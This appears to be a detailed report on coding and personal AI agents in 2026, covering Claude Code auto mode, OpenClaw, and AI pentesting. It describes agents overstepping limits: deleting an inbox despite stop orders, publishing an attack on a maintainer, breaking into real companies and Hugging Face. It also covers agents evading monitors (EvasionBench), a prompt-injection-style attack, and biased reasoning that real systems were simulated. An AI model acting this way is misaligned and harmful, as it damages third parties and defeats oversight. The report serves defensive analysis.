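Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

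Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with prompt injections in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and all 720 attempts failed. But prompt injections succeeded against Claude's newest models only 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models had improved but very weak evidence about the classifier. Because repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent, the clean result is still compatible with attacks working in about 4% of similar scenarios, if the 72 are a fair sample. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the ones under test.

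Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a pilot with Anthropic. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some that the classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on the full collection of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised the examples.

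Willison preferred auto mode to constant prompts but noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. He had predicted a Challenger-scale disaster for coding agents in 2026 and wrote that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong".

### Rehberger's attack

Less than two weeks after the change took effect, Rehberger published an attack that led Claude Code to run a stranger's code in auto mode, with a reported success rate of up to 80%. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* counts only 15 runs, five for each of three versions, and ten of them succeeded. Rehberger warned against treating this as a general rate. Even so, the ten successes show that the 0% from the commissioned test applied only to its 72 scenarios, not to the product in general.

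The classifier had trouble because each step looked reasonable by itself and the harm came from their combination. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. This may be because the classifier can't read the agent's explanations or the output of its commands, so it has little way to tell clean-up from destruction. Hiding the explanations keeps an agent from persuading the classifier to allow a harmful action, but it may also have kept Claude from explaining why it needed to stop the program.

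Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. Rehberger advised putting unattended agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping home folders and credentials away from them.

Three days later Willison added a correction. A user named hyperpape had pointed out on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the files and tools around the agent make an innocent action harmful. The damage to the computer's owner would be the same as from a prompt injection, but Rehberger's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that its models resist planted instructions, and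 training them to resist better might not have helped.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it didn't consider the attack a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, Anthropic called auto mode a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, and said the real boundary was operating-system isolation combined with network traffic controls. Rehberger thought this was hard to reconcile with the 0% figure. Crosley defended Anthropic's answer as honest and blamed the marketing.

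The answer agrees with Anthropic's engineers, who in May described auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and no substitute for one. But the August change made auto mode the default and left users to turn on the sandbox themselves. Anthropic has an argument for this order, since a sandbox needs upkeep and auto mode takes almost no effort to use. People who used to run agents without any checks are better off. Users who assume the safer default is safe enough remain at risk, and nothing about the change would lead them to set up the sandbox that Anthropic itself considers necessary.

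Later research gives practitioners another reason to want that boundary. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something a monitor forbids. With no attacker involved and three tries at each task, the agents attempted to get around the monitor in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%. They split up forbidden operations, disguised commands, or kept trying until the monitor no longer tracked the earlier steps. EvasionBench didn't test auto mode, which hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, but the results suggest that an agent just trying to finish a job can eventually get past a check on each action.

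### What changed afterwards

On September 1 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which auto mode no longer automatically approves certain attempts to reach beyond the agent's own environment, such as requests for the host machine's cloud credentials. Auto mode now also asks the user the first time Claude reads a file outside its working folders, and the user can refuse all such reads from then on. This narrows the gap left by unrestricted reading, but Crosley found nothing in the release notes suggesting that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack. The release also fixed a bug in the sandbox, which had failed to block forbidden addresses written with a dot at the end.

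Anthropic has kept auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to its documentation, except for organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. It warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The classifier's list of blocked actions has grown from more than 20 rules to more than 40. The classifier also enforces instructions that a user gives in conversation, such as telling Claude not to publish any code. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, which may remove the message containing the instruction. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs certainty.

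The sandbox and the classifier now work together. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default. When a command needs access, Claude names the hosts and the classifier reviews them along with the command. If the classifier approves, the command can reach those hosts, but the permission applies only to that command. This is much stricter than a permanent allowlist, but it means a model decides when to open the operating system's boundary, and the May account warned about depending on a model in this way. A developer who wants a limit that no model can relax still needs either an outer wrapper, such as a home-made jail, or a policy that an administrator has locked.

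### Where Codex draws the line

OpenAI's Codex also separates what a command can reach from who approves it. Bolin writes that each session starts with a message to the model listing which files and network functions the sandbox allows and when to ask the user for permission. Like Claude Code, Codex has a mode that reduces the need for human approval, called Auto-review, and one for users who want no restrictions, called Full Access. Sean, a blogger, warns in *Sandbox & Approval Modes Compared*, a guide to five coding agents, that names like "auto" and "full access" hide very different levels of risk, because only some of these modes keep the agent in a sandbox.

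In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access. Auto-review seems to have stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. Auto mode could not have shown as large a measurable effect with models that already resisted nearly every attack. However, a competitor paid for the test, which left out the protections in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

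OpenAI gave the environment the same priority after a September 2026 incident involving one of its own agents, not a customer's copy of Codex. The agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. According to Crosley, a monitor raised an alarm about 12 minutes after the request that got through. It had underestimated the seriousness of some other outside requests, partly because it counted attempts that returned nothing useful as failures. OpenAI improved its monitoring but relied on two separate network controls to prevent a repeat, and said that either would have blocked the request.

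## OpenClaw and agents that hold their owner's accounts

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger built it, and a non-profit foundation now develops it. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reports that it can send email, fill in a calendar, shop, browse the web and control desktop apps, and that it remembers conversations from months earlier. It can also run shell commands and write code. But OpenClaw acts in its owner's name, through accounts that other people and companies trust, while a coding agent in a jail works on one project, where version control can reverse many of its mistakes.

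OpenClaw spread very quickly. According to Willison (2026), Steinberger made the first commit on November 25, 2025, and by mid-February the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub. United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* reports 363,000 stars in April. Users give stars to projects they like, so stars measure interest rather than installations, but few open-source projects have ever attracted so much interest. On January 30, Willison (2026) called OpenClaw his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster" in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*.

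### One trusted owner

OpenClaw's maintainers designed it for one person. In February, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) page told owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. When a stranger sends a message, the software replies with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The maintainers wrote that in most failures "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", with no fancy exploit involved.

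The maintainers acknowledge that pairing can't block a hostile email sent to the owner's inbox. A mail account by itself supplies all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

By default, OpenClaw also runs commands on the host computer without asking, and the owner has to turn on its sandbox. The maintainers say that running commands without asking is intentional. According to OpenClaw's security page in May, they usually close reports of successful prompt injection unless the attacker also got past a sandbox, a login or some other documented boundary.

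### What users did about it

Many users bought a separate computer for the agent. McEachen & Co.'s *How to Set Up OpenClaw on a Dedicated Mac Mini* describes a setup that took a weekend, most of it spent on decisions that come before the install command, such as which accounts to use. The guide is by someone who says he is not a security expert. SkyPilot, whose blog promotes running OpenClaw in the cloud, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and many Hacker News users bought Mac minis to run it. SkyPilot recommends a rented virtual machine instead, because the user can destroy it and start again.

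A cheaper version is a separate user account on a computer the owner already has. Halfday's *Securing Your AI Agent on macOS with User Isolation* describes an assistant that had shell access on the Mac mini where its owners kept their SSH keys. The owners created a restricted macOS user for it in about 20 minutes.

These arrangements protect the owner's files, but not an inbox that the owner logs the agent in to. Protecting the inbox requires separate online accounts for the agent. *24 Hours with OpenClaw (Including Sleep)* describes a user who created a new Apple account for the agent and shared personal data with it only as needed. The user suspected that many people would just sign in with their main account. *How to Harden OpenClaw Security* recommends "burner accounts", along with a firewall and an isolated server.

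A spending limit can also cap the damage. Willison once let Claude Code use a hosting account with a $5 budget. But a limit on one account doesn't cover the others, and an agent that shops with a saved credit card could quickly spend far more.

Some developers decided that OpenClaw itself was the problem. Gavriel Cohen wrote NanoClaw, a much smaller assistant that runs each agent in a container. NanoClaw's comparison table lists about 29,300 lines of code for NanoClaw and 434,453 for OpenClaw, with 12 and 70 direct dependencies respectively. One complaint about OpenClaw in the documentation for a NanoClaw fork is that "You can't really audit what it's doing". A smaller program is easier to check, but a comparison table from a competing project is not a substitute for an audit.

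Cohen told VentureBeat that a container confines a prompt injection to the container "and its specific communication channel". This still leaves the valuable part of a mail assistant, its access to email, exposed to the injection.

### What the project adopted

OpenClaw's maintainers took up a good deal of this. The table lists changes in the software and in its security guidance over 2026.

| When | What the project had added or documented |
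|---|---|
| Version 2026.2.24 | More phrases that halt the agent, including "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that" |
| By May | Advice to give an agent that a company team shares its own machine, system user, browser profile and accounts |
| By May | A suggestion to give the agent its own phone number |
| By May | A bar on the agent loosening its own command approvals, and a short list of the settings it may change |
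| By May | A scan that blocks plugins containing apparently dangerous code |
| Version 2.0, August | An installer that refuses to expose OpenClaw to a network without a login |

The ban on changing approvals closes the kind of security hole that Rehberger found in Copilot, Amp and Kiro. The chip maker NVIDIA now advises its customers, much as the early users did, to run the agent on an isolated machine with dedicated accounts and only the access it needs.

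Most of the users' precautions, however, became advice rather than defaults. Version 2.0 included more than 16,000 code contributions, according to TechSpot (2026), and Rudolph writes in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that the release started with making installation easier. Setup now searches the computer for the owner's existing AI subscriptions and keys, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. In notes from October, dsebastien found the security defaults unchanged, with the sandbox and command approvals still off.

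OpenClaw's *Security* nevertheless described the defaults as "conservative" in November. That is partly fair, because the defaults are strict about who can talk to the agent but lax about what it can do afterwards. Neither of the two best-documented incidents involved a stranger gaining access.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her email. Because of her role, she became the most talked-about person at the company for a day, according to Fortune (2026). She explains what went wrong in her own posts, which Willison reproduces with a screenshot.

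She told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. The shortened version left out her instruction.

The agent then began deleting email. One of its commands carried the comment "Nuclear option", followed by a plan to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, and she ran to her Mac mini to shut it down.

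OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that an agent ignored a safety rule and deleted hundreds of emails. Yue gives a more useful explanation, which is that the rule was no longer in the text the model was reading when the agent started deleting. A more obedient model might therefore have done the same. The agent's failure to obey her later messages is harder to excuse, because she sent them while it was working. OpenClaw (2026) added two of her phrases to its stop list within days, but the software matches them strictly, so an owner who words the order differently may still have to stop the agent some other way.

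Even a perfect sandbox would not have saved the emails if it let the agent reach the mail service. The messages were on the provider's servers, and the agent deleted them with access that Yue had given it to work on that inbox. Keeping the agent on a separate computer may have made things worse, because she couldn't shut it off from where she was. Blocking the mail service would have prevented the deletions, but it would also have left her no reason to run the agent.

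Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions without interfering with the task, because she had asked only for suggestions. A rule in the software requiring a click before anything is deleted would also have prevented them. Compaction can't remove such a rule, because it sits outside the conversation, like a deny rule in Claude Code.

### The agent that turned on a maintainer

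Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. That same month, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and he rejected it. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent responded with a 1,100-word public attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had read its post but not his.

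It was unclear at first whether a person had ordered the attack. Shambaugh collected the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the post eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The record suggests that nobody was typing each step, but Shambaugh recognised that an owner could have told the agent in advance to retaliate, and he thought both possibilities were bad.

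The operator later came forward and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he said he had not asked for the post or read it before it appeared, and that his messages to the agent were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want". He has an obvious interest in saying so. He also left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md. The default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", addressed to the agent, so either the owner or the agent can rewrite it. The operator published his copy, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it looked.

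No sandbox would have stopped this either, unless it also stopped the agent from contributing to open-source projects. The agent needed a GitHub account for that work, and it had a website where it was supposed to write about its experiences. It used both roughly as intended. An approval step before each post would have given the operator a chance to block this one, but an operator who said "Respond how you want" might well have approved it without reading it.

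The usual advice to give an agent its own accounts didn't help Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun already had its own name, which protected the operator's reputation but left Shambaugh with nobody to hold responsible.

### Reach and authority

The two incidents support an argument that sandboxes don't address the main risk from this kind of agent. A sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach, but Yue's agent and MJ Rathbun did their damage within systems their owners had connected them to, using permissions they had been given there.

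In July, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguished containment, which limits what an agent can reach, from bounded authority, which limits what the agent may do once it gets there. CoSAI (2026) gives the example of an assistant running on Claude that was trying to get its Australian owner into a gym class. The assistant found that the gym's booking system had "zero authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations", and it cancelled a stranger's. CoSAI identifies bounded authority as the missing control, because the agent was entitled to use the booking system and containment had nothing to block.

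Containment is still useful for OpenClaw. Owners extend the agent with downloadable "skills" from a public collection called ClawHub, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports an experiment by the researcher O'Reilly that showed how easily someone could mount an attack through one. Halfday's restricted user is well suited to containing a malicious skill that searches for SSH keys. CoSAI treats the two controls as equally necessary.

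CoSAI proposes specifying four things for every action: who it is for, what it does, what it acts on, and under which conditions. Permission to use the booking system would become permission to cancel one member's own bookings. This resembles the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem. CoSAI also wants a checkpoint outside the agent's control to examine each action, and any helper agent to have no more authority than the agent that started it.

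Narrower credentials would have worked best for Yue. They are harder to arrange for the gym, because the owner can't limit what a key allows if the gym's server doesn't check it. A proxy on the owner's side could allow cancellations only for known booking numbers, but someone would have to write similar rules for every service the agent uses. Key substitution wouldn't help, because the agent was using the right key at the right address.

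Requiring approval for irreversible acts is easier to add and works with services that offer only broad permissions. The requests have to be rare, or users will tire of them as they do of other prompts. Approval also has to cover a command's effect, not just the command itself. One command in Yue's screenshot was meant to loop until everything old was gone, so a single careless approval could have removed it all.

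Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, thinks trying to contain OpenClaw is hopeless. She argues that without its dangerous powers, it is ChatGPT with extra steps: "It's only useful when it's dangerous." That seems too pessimistic about Yue's case, where the agent was useful for reading and sorting and didn't yet need the power that made it dangerous. Her objection is stronger for someone who wants an assistant to answer mail, pay bills and make bookings while they sleep, because those actions are hard to undo.

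Giving an agent its own identity protects other people most, provided that identity can be traced to a person. CoSAI asks that each agent carry a verified identity and a record of who delegated authority to it. Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce something similar, with operators liable for what their agents do. A burner account gives the agent a separate identity but doesn't show who owns it. Few owners are likely to volunteer that information, because doing so protects strangers but gives up some of the owner's privacy.

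## Penetration testers' rules of engagement and AI agents that attack

A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems with permission, under written rules of engagement. Those rules define what the tester may do once inside, which many OpenClaw owners left undefined for their agents.

The owner of the systems authorises a penetration test in writing. A list names the targets, and often nearby systems the tester must leave alone. The test has a start date and an end date, the client names a contact who can stop it, and the tester keeps a log. *Penetration Testing Scope* (Khalil, 2026) adds prohibited techniques and limits on how fast the tester sends requests. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) has a separate entry for third parties, which matters because a client can't consent to an attack on the company that hosts its website. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE)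 for Continuous Internal Security Testing* allows one password attempt per hour on each employee's network account, presumably so nobody gets locked out.

### What holds a human tester to the agreement

These five controls are mostly not technical. The authorisation is a written document, and RootShell's *Scope & Rules of Engagement*, a set of study notes, describes the agreement as a contract that protects both sides. Testers load the list of targets into their scanning tools, but they can usually still reach a nearby server that isn't on it. A client can enforce the end date by closing the test accounts, although an attack over the internet may not need an account. The emergency contact can only call and ask the tester to stop. Logging is the most automatic of the controls, because testing tools record much of what they do.

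The rest depends on the tester's judgement and on the consequences of ignoring the agreement. A tester who can't tell whether a server belongs to the client has good reason to ask first, because a wrong guess could lead to a lawsuit, prosecution or the end of their career.

Clients sometimes weaken their technical defences because they trust the tester. Microsoft's *Rules of Engagement* tells teams that request a review not to let their web firewalls block traffic automatically, because blocking slows the tester down. Testers also complain that clients set too many limits. Zeltser argues in *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* that many tests fail to imitate a real attacker because the client defined the scope too narrowly.

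### When the tester is an agent

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, and it has no career to lose. Companies that use agents to attack systems therefore need another way to restrain the agents, and most of those that publish their methods have chosen limits outside the model.

*A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents*, published in August 2026 by the penetration-testing firm Sprocket Security, distinguishes behavioural controls, such as a prompt instruction to stay within scope, from structural ones, such as a network allowlist that the model can't change. Sprocket uses instructions for judgements that are hard to write as code, but wants structural controls wherever a mistake would be severe, because a prompt injection or a new model version can make an agent disregard an instruction. It considers a tool fit only for supervised tests if its scope exists only in a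 prompt.

Sprocket also explains that testers can't simply adopt a lab's guardrails, because those exist to prevent harm and a testing agent is contracted to cause some. The firm therefore asks whether the agent took the right harmful action, against the right system, and did no more harm than the test required. An agent that finds a way into a customer database should read only enough to prove it has access.

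Shah, who wrote *AI Pentesting* for Aikido, a company that sells an AI pentesting tool, assumes that agents "will drift eventually". For example, an agent testing a practice copy of a website will sometimes follow a link to the live one. To prevent this, Aikido inspects every outgoing request and blocks any destination that isn't on the allowlist. It also wants proof that the customer owns the target before a test begins, because otherwise people could use the tool to attack systems they don't own.

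The documentation of other products shows how penetration testers' existing controls can be applied to AI agents. Escape's *Guardrails for AI Pentesting* describes how the company enforces a test's scope at the network boundary, inside the agents and in their prompts. A customer sets a maximum duration of between 6 and 24 hours, after which the test stops automatically, so the time limit doesn't depend on anyone choosing to obey it. An administrator can cancel every running test in the organisation with one setting. CodeWall's *Safety & Guardrails* promises a log that people can review live, a button that stops any test, and an agent that interacts only with authorised targets. A buyer would be wise to ask whether a network filter or a sentence in a prompt enforces that last restriction, since the description could fit either.

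ROE Gate puts the rules of engagement in a file that a separate program consults before each action. The program checks the schedule first, then the scope, then a list of things the agent may never do. Edge cases go to a second language model that sees none of the agent's context. The boundary therefore again depends partly on a model's judgement, although the agent has less opportunity to persuade this model.

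A scope check written as a prompt can fail because of one lenient rule. *OOS check system* gives a model mostly strict rules for deciding whether a web address is in scope, but one rule accepts any address within a character or two of a permitted one, on the assumption that somebody mistyped it. The accepted address may belong to another company.

In April 2026 OWASP put much of this into a draft, the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026). It requires even the simplest products to have a kill switch, a check on scope before every action, and a list of permitted actions enforced outside the model. An agent that is unsure about the scope must ask a person. Only from the second of three tiers must products keep the log where the agent can't alter it. According to OWASP's *APTS*, the project's home page, the standard has 173 requirements, but nobody certifies products against them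 and vendors may assess themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance, which is involved in a second draft standard, calls OWASP's an early-stage draft. Both drafts are better evidence of where testers think the limits should be than of how many products set them there.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

AI labs also use agents to attack computer systems. Their capability evaluations often include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine in a made-up company and find a hidden piece of information. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during such a test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents.

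Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, built all the exercises involved. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the environment was connected to the internet.

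Four of the six runs hit the same real company. Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company, made no progress, and found a real one with almost the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In at least one run it also deleted a user's account. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but continued, reasoning that any system it could reach from the exercise must be part of it.

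In the second incident, which spread further, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, hoping the fictional company would install it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that the internet around it was simulated. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later said that all 15 probably belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. One company leaked its credentials in the process, and Claude used them to get into that company's live database.

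In the third, the environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses for a replacement and broke into a company unrelated to the exercise. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, failed to end the exercise, and eventually broke into a stranger's machine, where it read one person's private information. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

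Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had shown the evidence from the PyPI run, piece by piece, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

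The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't a reliable estimate of the risk of using an attacking agent. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to other targets after making no progress on its intended one, which had become unreachable in two of them. In the fourth, Mythos 5 settled on its package plan early in the run, and Anthropic isn't sure whether that plan was the intended solution. The rate is probably much higher for exercises that can't be won. *Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hard exercise with open internet access in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

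### Down a tester's checklist

A penetration tester who read Anthropic's account would recognise most of the omissions. The table goes through the five controls.

| Control | What usually holds a human tester to it | In Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | The law and the contract | **Missing** for the real organisations, since Anthropic had authorised attacks on fictional ones |
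| List of targets | The tester's judgement, helped by tool settings | **Missing.** No prompt stated which systems were in scope, and no filter blocked the others |
| Time window | Dates in the contract, sometimes accounts that expire | **Partly present.** Runs had limits, but one target shut down while the agent was still working |
| Contact who can stop the test | A phone call | **Missing.** Nobody monitored the runs live, and the one agent that tried to stop couldn't |
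| Log | Testing tools and the tester's notes | **Present**, but Anthropic did not find the break-ins until months after the first |

Anthropic thought in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had listed the systems in scope. Its later experiments were less encouraging. Researchers replayed the PyPI run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in these incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an instruction at the start would have had many turns to lose its effect. A rule may work better when an agent reads it before it starts to go wrong, which the replays did not test. But the result fits Sprocket's reason for keeping the scope in code.

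Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It almost never raised the question of whether it was authorised to access the company's system, which any human tester has to settle before starting. When asked during replays whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorisation, it acknowledged every time that nobody had. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour. A notice on the company's own system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was harmless reading. A note from the operator forbidding access stopped it altogether.

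The missing contact may have mattered most. A tester whose target suddenly disappears calls the client. The early Opus 4.6 tried to do the equivalent by running a command meant to end the exercise, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic then tested what the internal research model would have done with a working exit, by telling it that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task in every replay, within four turns of losing its target. This control takes little effort to add, and it would have come into play before the agent touched anyone else's systems. But the exit needs to come early, because once the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of the replays.

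In the real exercise, the model eventually stopped by itself, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring in July. But in replays from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Newer models do better but are still unreliable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

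Stopping a run from outside requires somebody to notice it. AISI's agents behaved worse in some ways, since one invented fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. But AISI's security team received an alert about unusual traffic on the morning of July 28 and shut down every run within an hour. Catching the agents was partly luck, because the alert came from general monitoring and the activity had begun three days earlier. In Anthropic's case, no alarm sounded. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic could initially reach had noticed the break-in, and they had signed no contract saying who would tell them or pay for the damage. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* mentions liability and disclosure among the questions such incidents raise.

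The log was detailed enough to reconstruct what had happened almost action by action, which is more than many human testers could offer. It is less dependable for detecting reckless behaviour when another model reads it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for such behaviour after the fact. It would have missed the PyPI incident because it also accepted Claude's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, catch these behaviours reliably.

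Some of these omissions were deliberate. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking to see what the model could do without them, much as Microsoft asks its teams to stop their firewalls from blocking a tester. AISI left the internet open because a human attacker would have access to it. Zeltser would probably approve of the realism. But Microsoft's tester still has a contract and a written scope, and testing firms write down the limits even for colleagues they have trusted for years. AISI hadn't told its agents what was off limits online. It explained that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

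### An old scanner with a wide range

Security practitioners had seen automated tools attack strangers before, as the veteran security researcher Thomas Ptacek pointed out in July while discussing the Hugging Face intrusion. He thought a model from 2025 could have carried out that intrusion. Testers have used programs that scan networks and exploit what they find for decades. If someone points such a program at the whole internet instead of the office network, it will break into random people's computers, which Ptacek found "not really very startling".

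Much of Anthropic's evidence supports him. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected pages rather than new flaws. All the incidents had the same cause, a network connection that nobody had checked, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environment had been sealed as intended. A tester who ran a scanner unchecked in the same environment would have had to make similar apologies.

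But a scanner works through the range it is given. If a target doesn't respond, it reports that and finishes. Claude's range was, in effect, one fictional company, and it went outside that range because it was still trying to win. Nobody had listed the company whose database Mythos 5 entered as a target, and Claude didn't know the company existed when it published the package. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* warns that a company that authorises an agent to attack its own systems may find that the agent has targeted its suppliers. Ptacek granted that language models give scanners an intentionality they didn't have before, but he doubted that this gave them new capabilities.

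The comparison is right about the first fix but leaves out others. With a scanner, it is mostly enough for someone to check the target range before starting it. An agent chooses targets during the run, perhaps thirty hours in, so something has to check each outgoing request, as Aikido and Escape say they do. Unlike a scanner, an agent also needs a way to report that the job can't be done. However, an agent did mostly keep away after reading a notice that access was forbidden, which a scanner would not have done.

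Checking addresses isn't enough either. A test environment that let its agents download packages from PyPI might also let them publish there, much as Cowork's allowlist let files out through an approved address. The list of targets would have to include what the agent may do at each one, just as Praetorian's limits testers to one password attempt an hour.

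## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass the test. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that traces the events back to a note one agent left for others on May 12.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block hacking in its products, to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with more safeguards in place. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release.

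OpenAI also let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, study the agents' records. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential material. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI itself is the main source for the weeks before that and for what its staff did.

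### From a note to a break-in

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared package service asking for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide not to stop the test |
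| July 4–6 | The agents overload the service and it fails. OpenAI discovers the compromise and rebuilds the service |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working keys to Hugging Face accounts exposed online |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
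| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to high-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work as a unit) in less than 13 hours.

The agents made little use of most of this access. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even so, agents copied some private data into public datasets, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines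 and replace credentials.

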